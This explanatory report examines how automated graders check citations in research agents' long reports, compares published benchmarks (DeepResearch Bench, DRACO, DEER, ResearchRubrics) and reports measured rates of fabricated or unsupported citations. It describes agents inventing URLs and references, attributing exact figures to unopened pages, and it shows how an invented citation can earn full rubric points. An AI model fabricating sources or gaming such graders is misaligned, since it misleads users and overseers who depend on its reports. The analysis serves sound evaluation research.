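# Do automated graders of long research tasks reward plausible citations over verified claims?

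## What does an automated grader of a research report check?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps and then writes a long report with citations, which are links or numbered notes that attach sources to statements. Companies often sell this service as "deep research". If a user asks whether free public transport reduces car traffic, for example, the agent repeatedly searches, opens pages and takes notes, for minutes or sometimes hours, before it writes the report. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of automated judges from Yale University and IBM Research, divides this work into the user's query, the trajectory and the final answer. The trajectory records the agent's reasoning at each step, its call to a tool such as a search engine, and the tool's response. The user gets the report and may also get the trajectory.

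Grading such a report is slow because the question has no single right answer, and so there is no answer key. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), finance experts each spent tens of hours grading one report on a listed company. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a single difficult scientific claim takes hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. The paper's own 944 checked claims took over 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes each. Experts also make mistakes. PhD-level specialists, working alone on reports in their own fields, judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained planted errors, so the figure mostly reflects errors the specialists missed.

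Comparing ten agents on a hundred questions produces a thousand reports, which would take one person five years to grade at ten hours each. Developers therefore use a grader, an automated procedure that turns a report into a score. The grader includes a judge, a language model that gives a verdict on the whole report, a single claim or a single citation. Many graders have the judge mark the report against a rubric, a list of weighted pass-or-fail criteria.

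### One claim and seven checks

In an invented example, a report contains the sentence "Free buses cut car traffic in Norhaven by 12%" and cites the town council's evaluation of the scheme. The sentence and its source form a claim-citation pair. A grader can run seven checks on this pair, each harder than the one before.

| Check | What the grader needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens | The address and a web connection | Almost nothing, and no model |
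| The work exists | A catalogue, a database of papers or a web archive | A lookup, at times a few minutes of a person's time |
| The page is on the topic | The claim and the text of the page | One call to a judge |
| The page supports the claim | The claim and the text of the page | One call to a judge |
| The claim is no stronger than the page | The full passage with its qualifications | One call, on a longer text |
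| The claim is true | Other sources on the same matter | Cents to about a dollar for a search agent, up to hours for an expert |
| Nothing important is missing | Knowledge of the whole subject | Close to the price of doing the research again |

In report-only grading, the judge receives the report but not the sources, so it cannot carry out any of the first five checks. It can notice that a citation is there, that the address looks like a council's, and that 12% sounds plausible given what it learned in training. In source-aware grading, the judge also receives the text of the cited page.

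Before a program can check a citation, it has to match it with the claims it is meant to support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) splits a report into sentences and treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering the uncited sentences before it. But according to *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, most checkers test only sentences that carry a citation marker, so they miss uncited claims. An agent could then improve its score by leaving its weakest claims uncited. *DEER* sorts claims into six types and also checks uncited claims whose support appears elsewhere in the report.

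A grader doesn't need a language model to check whether a link opens. Onweller and colleagues' framework scores a page 1 if it returns readable content and 0 if the request hits an error, times out or is blocked. A 0 proves little, because the Norhaven council may have rebuilt its website or the page may be behind a paywall.

A working link doesn't prove that the cited work exists, because the link can open on the council's home page even if the council never evaluated anything. A fabricated citation points to a work or page that never existed. Haque and colleagues found one supporting the claim that the software company Synopsys was buying its competitor Ansys for about 35 billion dollars. The cited press-release address returned an error, and after searching the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, they concluded that the page had never existed. No archive holds every page, so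 a page's absence is strong evidence but not proof.

To check the topic, the judge reads all or part of the page. Onweller and colleagues cut the text to 5,000 characters, which is enough to see that a document is about buses in Norhaven but not enough to reach a figure on page 40. The judge then checks whether the source contains or implies the claim. The evaluation might count bus passengers and never mention cars, in which case it is on topic but does not support the claim. Haque and colleagues give a real example, in which a report said that a British competition inquiry into Amazon ended in February 2024 and cited the regulator's page on the inquiry. The timetable on that page lists the closing date as 3 November.

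Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such cases in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* One of their false claims describes the Taylor series, a tool of calculus, as a finite sum and cites a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. A judge should find that the citation is on topic but doesn't support the claim. Each verdict takes one call to a judge, and the most expensive of the eight judges they tested cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest.

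If the evaluation found a 12% fall on two town-centre roads during the school holidays, the sentence about Norhaven is an overclaim, meaning it is stronger, broader or more exact than its source allows. Even with the right page, the judge must find the qualification and take it into account. A pass-or-fail verdict suits such cases badly. Leung and colleagues asked six judges for a score of 0 or 1, and in 29% of the cases on which the judges disagreed, at least one gave 0.5.

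To check whether a claim is true, the grader has to look beyond the cited page, because the page itself may be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that language-model agents searching for outside evidence cost $0.18 to $1.16 per claim, or roughly $54 to $348 for a report with 300 claims. *CompareDR* (2026), which compares nine research systems, includes a check of this kind. One report explained why the monitoring program Prometheus uses more memory under certain settings. The program's official documentation confirmed the explanation, and the report's evidence score rose from 4 to 5.

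The last check is for omissions. The report might leave out three other towns that made their buses free and saw no change in traffic, even though every citation in it may be sound. To notice the gap, a grader needs an expert's list of what a good report must contain, or it has to search the subject from scratch. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes to measure research agents partly by "audit effort", that is, whether a person can verify a report faster than they could redo the work. Checking for omissions will often take at least as long as redoing the work.

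### Support is not truth

A claim can be true even when the source cited for it does not support it. One report examined by Haque and colleagues put Amazon's shares outstanding at about 10.6 billion. Other sources confirm the number, but the cited page, an analyst's note on Amazon's quarterly results, does not include it. A judge that checks support should fail this citation even though the number is correct, because a reader who follows the link to check the number will not find it.

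The opposite case, a claim that is supported but not true, came up in early research that graded answers on support. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answer questions using a text-only web browser. It collected quotations as it browsed, so that people could judge its accuracy without doing their own research. Labelers compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues argued that using references is practical because labelers can follow a clear procedure for judging support and agree about it more often than about truth. They also warned that this procedure encourages a model to pick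 references that labelers will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Raters marked whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and the researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers. The reward model received the quotation but not the surrounding page, so a qualification two lines later could not affect the score.

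On a filtered set of factual search queries, raters found 80% of the best system's answers both plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, 59.3% of answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's slogan. Raters accepted the quotation as support, although they had been instructed to reject any answer they knew to be false. Menick and colleagues partly blame the requirement to support answers with quotations, since web pages don't deny that Red Bull makes wings grow and the system therefore has nothing to quote for a true answer.

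### Citation recall and citation precision

In April 2023 Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned support into two numbers, with people as the raters:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Both recall and precision are necessary, because a response that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Liu and colleagues audited four search engines and found that the responses people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations. They suspect that engines that copy from their sources cite accurately but often fail to answer the question.

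A month later Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. It relies on an entailment model, φ, which reads two texts and returns 1 if the first implies the second and 0 if not. Let s be a statement, C the passages it cites, joined into one text, and c one of those passages:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

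precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

ALCE averages recall over the statements in a response and precision over its citations. For example, a response might say "Norhaven made its buses free in 2022, and traffic fell by 12%" and cite three passages. One gives the date, another gives the traffic figure, and the third describes the town hall. Recall is 1 because the passages together imply the sentence. Neither the date passage nor the traffic passage supports the whole sentence alone, but both count as precise because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported. The town hall passage adds no support, so precision is two thirds.

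The entailment model matched human labels 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Gao and colleagues also tested whether their measure could be gamed by copying the top search result and citing it. This produced almost perfect citation scores, and they could detect the copying only with separate measures of fluency and correctness.

ALCE used 100-word passages from a fixed collection, so there was no need to check whether a link opened or a work existed. But research agents cite whole live web pages. Graders of their reports usually measure citation accuracy, the share of claim-citation pairs in which the source supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues report citation accuracy of 39 to 77% for leading models.

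### How a judge errs, and what the score is for

A judge can pass a bad citation or fail a good one. The false acceptance rate, or false positive rate, is the share of bad citations it passes. The false rejection rate, or false negative rate, is the share of good citations it fails.

A single overall figure can hide both false rejections and false acceptances. If a report has 80 good citations and 20 bad ones, and a judge passes 72 of the good and 5 of the bad, the judge's false rejection rate is 10% and its false acceptance rate is 25%. It would put the report's citation accuracy at 77%, close to the true 80%, because the errors partly cancel. A judge that passed every citation would be right about 80 of the 100 but would catch none of the bad ones.

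How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Some graders only rank systems, as *CompareDR* does, and the ranking may still hold if the judge is equally harsh on every system. Others select among drafts, as WebGPT's reward model did with its 64 answers, and the winner may be the draft whose bad citations the grader happened to miss.

The score can also serve as a training reward, so that the agent learns to write more of whatever scored well. Leung and colleagues expect an agent trained with a judge that has a high false acceptance rate to learn to produce the kinds of bad citation the judge accepts. If the judge has a high false rejection rate, they expect the agent to receive few rewards for sound work, and it may learn to hedge or to cite less. They infer this from the error rates of their eight judges and did not train an agent to test it.

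## How accurate are the citations in research agents' reports?

Most citations in research agents' reports lead to real pages on the right subject. It is much less clear how often those pages support the claims. Published figures for major companies' systems range from 39% to 94%, partly because the systems differ in quality and partly because researchers count in different ways.

### Does the cited page exist?

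Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine to separate fabricated addresses from pages that have gone offline. They requested every cited address and looked for an archived copy of each one that failed. They classed a failed address as stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it held none, meaning that the page probably never existed.

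They tested ten systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. Two were research agents, and the other eight were language models that ran a single search before answering. The share of fabricated addresses ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses checked | Did not open | Did not open and had no archived copy |
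|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (agent) | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents fabricate web addresses more often than models that search once (10.7% against 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, so the 10.7% mostly reflects that product. OpenAI's agent had a lower fabrication rate than any of the six single-search models from OpenAI and Google.

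The paper calls its rates conservative lower bounds. This is reasonable for links that don't open, because the researchers excluded every page that refused their request, and a few of those pages may be gone. But the fabrication rate can also be too high, because the method counts a real page as fabricated if it went offline before the archive copied it.

Rao and colleagues compared 32 fields, using 2,177 questions written by experts and collecting 168,021 web addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The share of addresses that didn't open ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude alone, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare. In healthcare, the share was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini. These rates include addresses that have gone stale as well as fabricated ones. The addresses came from each company's record of the search,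 which may list pages that the answer never cited.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth that checks whether an address works, and let the same three models use it while answering 435 of the questions. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. These figures leave out the 10 to 20% of addresses for which the program returned "unknown", often because a site had blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 "unknown" addresses from their main study in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1 to 2% of addresses would still be dead after the correction.

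A model also has to act on urlhealth's warnings. In an early trial, GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers failed.

More recent studies mostly find less fabrication. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied Rao and colleagues' method to conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and to test prompts run on newer models such as GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found that 1 to 2% of cited URLs were fabricated. These chat answers averaged between one and eight citations, so the models had fewer chances to fabricate one than they would in a long report.

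*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven research agents on the same cardiology task. Each agent had to find up to 20 papers from before 2005 that measured how strongly calcium binds to a heart protein. Each ran five times, and the researchers checked every reference by hand. The agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral 3.5 fabricated no references, and neither did Edison, a specialist tool for searching scientific literature. Qwen3.7-Plus fabricated 27 of its 60 references, and GLM-5.2 fabricated 20 of 69. Another 31 of Qwen's references pointed to real papers but got the authors, year or journal wrong, which left two without errors.

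One cardiology task can't establish a general rate, but the zeros are far below the results for models without web access. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested such models and found fabricated references in 35.3% of responses from the five first released in 2026. Searching seems to help a great deal, although Qwen and GLM fabricated references even in their research modes.

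### Does the page support the claim?

Onweller and colleagues ran all three checks on 14 models, using 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An agent built on each model wrote a report, and a program extracted the claim-citation pairs from the report's formatting, without using a language model. It recognized numbered notes, footnotes and ordinary links, and split a range of notes into separate citations.

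For the support check, the judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the cited page. It gave 1 if the page supported the claim or was consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicted the claim, the facts were absent, or the judge was unsure. A low score doesn't mean that the sources contradicted the report. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't name the model they used.

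| Model | Questions with a validly cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
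| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

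The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored above 94% on whether their links worked and above 80% on whether the linked pages were relevant, but between 39% and 77% on whether those pages supported the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were 29 percentage points apart on support, but a grader that checked only whether links worked and were on topic would score them about the same.

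Small differences in the support column probably mean little, because each model may have answered only about 30 questions. Rates such as 16.7% and 83.3% correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 30 but not out of 130. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

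Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search by limiting their tool calls. Links and relevance stayed above 92% at every limit, while support fell.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, page supports claim | Claude Opus 4.6, page supports claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
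| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average fall of about 42%, which is in percentage points and averages a drop of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Claude lost 28%.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model that has read many pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. Their counting method may also contribute. An agent that has read more can combine several sources in one sentence, and that sentence may fail when checked against each page separately, even if the pages support it together.

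The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't say how many pairs each figure is based on. The starting scores of 78.6% and 80.0% could come from as few as 14 and five pairs, respectively. GPT-5.4's score fell unevenly, by 33 points between two and ten calls, fewer than nine between ten and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150.

An earlier audit of public products, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), found that a research mode can cite far more accurately than ordinary search. It put 303 questions to nine search and research products, with results as of August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 split each answer into statements. A judge then compared every statement with every source the answer listed, including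 sources the statement didn't cite, and gave about 80,000 verdicts in total.

Comparing every statement with every listed source lets the researchers measure more than citation accuracy. They can also find statements that no listed source supports, and sources that support a statement but aren't cited for it. In their worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The judge finds ten cases where a source supports a statement, and the answer cites the source in only four of them, so its "citation thoroughness" is 4/10.

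| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

GPT-5's citations were 79.1% accurate in its research mode, compared with 31.4% in its ordinary search mode. The modes differ in more than the amount of searching, so this doesn't refute the overload explanation, but it shows that long research can still produce accurate citations.

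Some of the audit's figures may be unreliable. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, so an accuracy of 58% implies three or four accurate citations, but the 97.5% figure implies far fewer than one supported, relevant statement. These figures could both hold only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant, or if a few answers skewed the averages.

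The judge is another source of error. On 100 pairs that people also checked, its verdicts correlated with the human verdicts at 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement.

### Citing pages that the agent never opened

A cited page can support a claim even if the agent never read the page, for example because it guessed correctly or relied on a search result's summary. Detecting this requires checking the agent's trajectory, not just comparing the report with the page.

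Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined trajectories from two open research frameworks on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. Open Deep Research ran on GPT-5, and Step Deep Research ran on Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-5, acting as the judge, found claims unsupported by the retrieved evidence in 25 of Open Deep Research's reports and 80 of Step Deep Research's. It found neglected contradictions or overreliance on one source in 10 and 23 reports respectively, and drift from the user's request in 51 and 7. Only 44 of Open Deep Research's reports and 13 of Step Deep Research's had none of these errors.

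In one task, an agent had to determine whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have measurable economic effects on its region. The agent failed to open several of the studies it cited, but still attributed exact figures to them, including 18,377 jobs and $1.5 billion of economic output for one airport. It also used internal placeholders as if they were citations. For another airport, it reported $153 million of direct spending without mentioning that a search result had given $295 million. Some of its figures may have come from search summaries, but a reader couldn't tell those from invented ones without opening the sources.

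The two frameworks' scores on the benchmark's own citation measure differed by only about five points (0.468 and 0.414), but one framework produced three times as many reports with unsupported claims as the other. That count measures something different, because it includes any report with even one unsupported claim. The judge may also have favored Open Deep Research, since both run on the same model.

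Yu and colleagues found similar behavior in agents that search for short answers. On 100 BrowseComp questions, the judge marked 17 runs by MiroThinker-30B, an open model built for research, and 20 by GPT-5 mini as relying on search summaries without opening the pages. Sometimes an agent can't open a page because the site blocks it, which happened in 392 of MiroThinker's 4,666 steps on these questions, or about 8%.

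### Why the published figures differ

Rao and colleagues report citation accuracy of 78 to 94% on DeepResearch Bench's own measure. On DRACO, another benchmark, the best system scores 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues, who drew some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, found 39 to 77%. These studies tested different systems, but differences in how citations are counted can produce gaps this large on their own.

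Suppose a report contains this invented passage: "Norhaven is a coastal town. Its buses had been losing passengers for years. The council made them free in 2022, and car traffic fell by 12%." The last sentence cites a news story, which gives the date, and the council's evaluation, which gives the traffic figure. Neither page mentions the coast or the falling passenger numbers. If the judge fails any statement that a page supports only in part, the score depends on the rule:

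| Counting rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Both citations cover all three sentences, and the judge reads each page alone | 0 of 6 pairs |
| Both citations cover only the last sentence, and the judge reads each page alone | 0 of 2 pairs |
| All three sentences count, and the judge reads the cited pages together | 1 of 3 sentences |
| Only the last sentence counts, split into two claims that each need one supporting page | 2 of 2 claims |

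Onweller and colleagues' parser follows the rule in the top row. That rule is fair if the writer meant the source to cover the whole passage. Otherwise, it counts some citations as failures that a reader wouldn't consider bad.

Measured citation accuracy also falls when uncited claims count as errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They counted a factual sentence as an error if it needed a citation and had none. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, they traced most of the final errors to the lead agent, which writes the report. In only about 31% of that agent's errors did its notes fail to support the sentence. In the rest, the notes supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the notes had no citation.

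A reader who checks a citation may find no support for the claim even though the system found evidence for it. Amani and colleagues studied chat answers and found that the citation placed directly after a claim supported it 30 to 46% of the time. Pages cited elsewhere in the same answer supported some of the other claims. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited.

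Blocked pages cause further differences in measured accuracy. Venkit and colleagues couldn't read about 15% of pages and left them out when they calculated support. If a report has 100 citations, of which 60 are sound and 15 are unreadable, its accuracy is 71% if the unreadable ones are left out and 60% if they count as failures. Leaving them out also affects the study's other measure, because a statement whose only source is behind a paywall can appear to have no support.

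A judge may also see only part of a page. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether their support check cuts pages to 5,000 characters, as their relevance check does, although their published algorithm passes the same stored page content to both. If it does, the judge would fail sound citations for facts that appear further down the page. This would help explain why relevance is so much higher than support. It could also explain part of the fall in support with more searching, if longer research draws on details deep in long documents. Repeating the support check on full pages would show whether cut pages lowered the scores.

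Some low figures are not meant to describe real reports. In the test that Leung and colleagues built to compare judges, only 18.4% of the citations support their claims, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. Judges' mistakes also shift every estimate, and researchers can correct for them only if they know the judges' error rates.

### The newest systems

The newest models in Onweller and colleagues' comparison are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. *CompareDR*, published in November 2026, includes ChatGPT Deep Research running on GPT-6, but it doesn't measure citation accuracy. Its evidence score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report, and its judge looks up only claims that could affect the verdict.

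The cardiology test by Romanov and colleagues offers some evidence about agents from mid-2026, because they also had to report measurements from the papers they found. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most papers, but only 54% of those on the experts' list. When an agent identified the right experiment and gave a number, that number was within a factor of two of the experts' value in 84 to 89% of cases, depending on the quantity. A factor of two is a loose standard for a citation. If Norhaven's evaluation had found a 12% fall in traffic, a report that said 20% would meet it.

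## What do rubrics ask about sources?

Most graders of research reports score completeness, reasoning and style as well as citations, and developers usually compare research agents by the overall score. Whether a sound citation earns more than an invented one depends on who wrote the criteria, how many points each criterion is worth, and whether the judge opens the cited pages. Four public benchmarks differ in all three respects.

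### Who writes the criteria, and how the points add up

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, built two separate graders. One of them, RACE, scores the quality of the report, and the judge itself writes the criteria. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It then writes weighted criteria for each dimension. None of the four dimensions is about sources. The judge marks both the report and a reference report against every criterion, and RACE compares the two totals:

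RACE score = report's total ÷ (report's total + reference's total)

A report scores 40% if it earns 6 points and the reference report earns 9, and 50% if they earn the same number. The reference reports came from Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025. When Du and colleagues checked that product's citations with their other grader, FACT, about 19% lacked support, so the reference reports probably contain unsupported claims.

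Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, used only criteria written by people. For each of 101 tasks, one person drafted the criteria, another revised them with the first, and a third made final adjustments. The result was 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per task. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and the judge marks it as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0):

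score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Perplexity, which sells a research agent, built *DRACO* (2026) with The LLM Data Company. Its 100 tasks began as requests that Perplexity users made in September and October 2025, chosen because the user had reacted badly to the answer. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific and demanding. Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, then developed about 39 criteria per task with a language model's help. If Perplexity's own agent scored above 90% on a task, the rubric went back for revision, as happened for about 45% of tasks.

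*DRACO*'s weights run from +20 down to −500, with the largest penalties for dangerous medical advice. It uses the same formula as Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, except that the judge gives only pass-or-fail verdicts and the score can't fall below zero, so further errors don't lower the score once penalties have cancelled all of a report's points.

*DEER*, from LG AI Research and two American universities, applies the same 101 items to all 50 of its tasks. The items are based on 80 published standards, such as guidelines for reporting clinical trials. The judge scores each item from 1 to 10, using an expert's notes on what a report on the topic must contain. *DEER* averages the item scores into five dimensions, such as analytical soundness and style. A separate program that checks claims supplies two more dimensions, and the overall score is the plain average of all seven.

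### Which judges open the cited pages

FACT checks citations against the text of the cited pages. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists each statement in the report with the URL cited for it and merges repeated statements. A tool then fetches the text of each page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement. FACT reports citation accuracy and the average number of supported claim-citation pairs per report.

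*DEER*'s claim checker also opens the pages. To find sources for uncited claims, a language model identifies the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on, and the program combines their citations:

sources to check = sentence's own citations + citations of the earlier sentences it depends on

For example, a report might cite the Norhaven council's evaluation for a 12% fall in traffic and later write, without a citation, that free buses eased congestion. FACT would skip the later sentence, while *DEER*'s program would check it against the council's page. Claims with no identifiable source go into a category that this step doesn't check.

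RACE doesn't open any pages, and it removes citation formatting before the judge reads the report because long or complicated citations can distort the scores. This makes it harder for an agent to raise its score with citations, but the agent also gets no credit for checking its claims.

Sharma and colleagues give their judge the report and one criterion at a time, and tell it to rely only on what the report explicitly contains. *DRACO*'s judge also grades the report one criterion at a time, and the published procedure has no step for fetching cited pages.

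| Grader | Who wrote the criteria | How the criteria count | Opens cited pages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, RACE | The judge, for each task | The judge sets the weights | No |
| Du and colleagues, FACT | The researchers, one test for all tasks | Each claim-citation pair passes or fails | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | People, for each task | Weights from −5 to +5 | No |
| *DRACO* | Experts with a model's help, for each task | Weights from −500 to +20 | No such step described |
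| *DEER*, 101 items | Experts, one list for all tasks | Five of seven equal dimensions | No |
| *DEER*, claim checker | Experts, one set of measures for all tasks | Two of seven equal dimensions | Yes |

### Presence, quality and support

Each source-related criterion in these benchmarks concerns whether a citation is present, whether the source is good, or whether the source supports the claim.

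One of Sharma and colleagues' criteria takes 4 points off a report on social media that makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations. A judge can check whether citations are present by looking at the report alone. *DEER*'s counts of citations and references also measure their presence.

About 12% of *DRACO*'s criteria concern citations, mainly whether the report cites primary documents, such as the Norhaven council's own evaluation rather than a news story about it. *DEER*'s guidelines treat academic journals and official statistics as reliable, and personal blogs and social media as unreliable. A judge can often tell whether a source meets these criteria from its title or web address. But an agent that invents a source can just as easily invent a prestigious one, so these criteria don't prevent fabrication unless someone opens the link.

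FACT's citation accuracy and *DEER*'s share of supporting citations both measure whether sources support the claims they are cited for. But a criterion can mention support that the judge has no way to test. Sharma and colleagues say their reference criteria check, among other things, that the references "actually support claims". Their judge is never given the references, so it can only assess whether a suitable-looking citation is there.

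Source-related criteria also make up a small part of most scores. They are 3.5% of Sharma and colleagues' criteria, or fewer than one per task. *DEER* gives them more weight. If it averages the measures within each dimension equally, about 9% of the overall score comes from measures of support, about 6% from the quality and diversity of sources, and another 11% from the amount of evidence and the number of citations and references. An agent could therefore raise its score about as much by citing more as by citing accurately.

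A rubric can reward correct claims without the judge opening any sources. About half of *DRACO*'s criteria, 20.5 per task, concern facts that the report must state correctly. An invented citation can't earn these points if the fact is wrong. But the judge compares the report with facts that experts wrote down in advance, so the agent gets the same points whether it found the fact in the cited source, found it elsewhere or remembered it from training. The criteria also can't cover every claim in a long report, so an invented figure that no expert anticipated may not lower the score.

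### What an invented citation is worth

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their scoring with a task that asks whether social media has done society more good or harm. They show three of its criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society, such as mental health and politics | +5 |
| Mentions laws or other policy responses in at least one area | +3 |
| Makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 |

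A report can earn at most 8 points on these three criteria. If it meets both positive criteria but cites nothing for its blanket statements, it gets 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points, or 50%. If the agent then attaches an invented study to each of those statements, the penalty no longer applies and the report gets all 8 points. It would also get 8 if the agent had found and read a real study for each statement.

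The judge would probably miss the invented citation because it cannot look up the study and its instructions limit it to the document. The criterion covers missing citations, not invented ones. The judge might still flag the citation if it looked wrong, for example if it named a journal that the judge could identify as nonexistent. Sharma and colleagues did not test invented citations, so this conclusion rests on their prompt and formula.

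A report can avoid some or all of the penalty by citing only some of the statements. If the judge decides that the penalty criterion is partly met, half the penalty applies and the report gets 6 out of 8. But Sharma and colleagues also use pass-or-fail scoring, which counts "partly met" as "not met", so the report loses nothing. In their example, a report that covers five areas, mentions no laws and makes some uncited blanket statements gets 3 points with partial verdicts and 5 without them.

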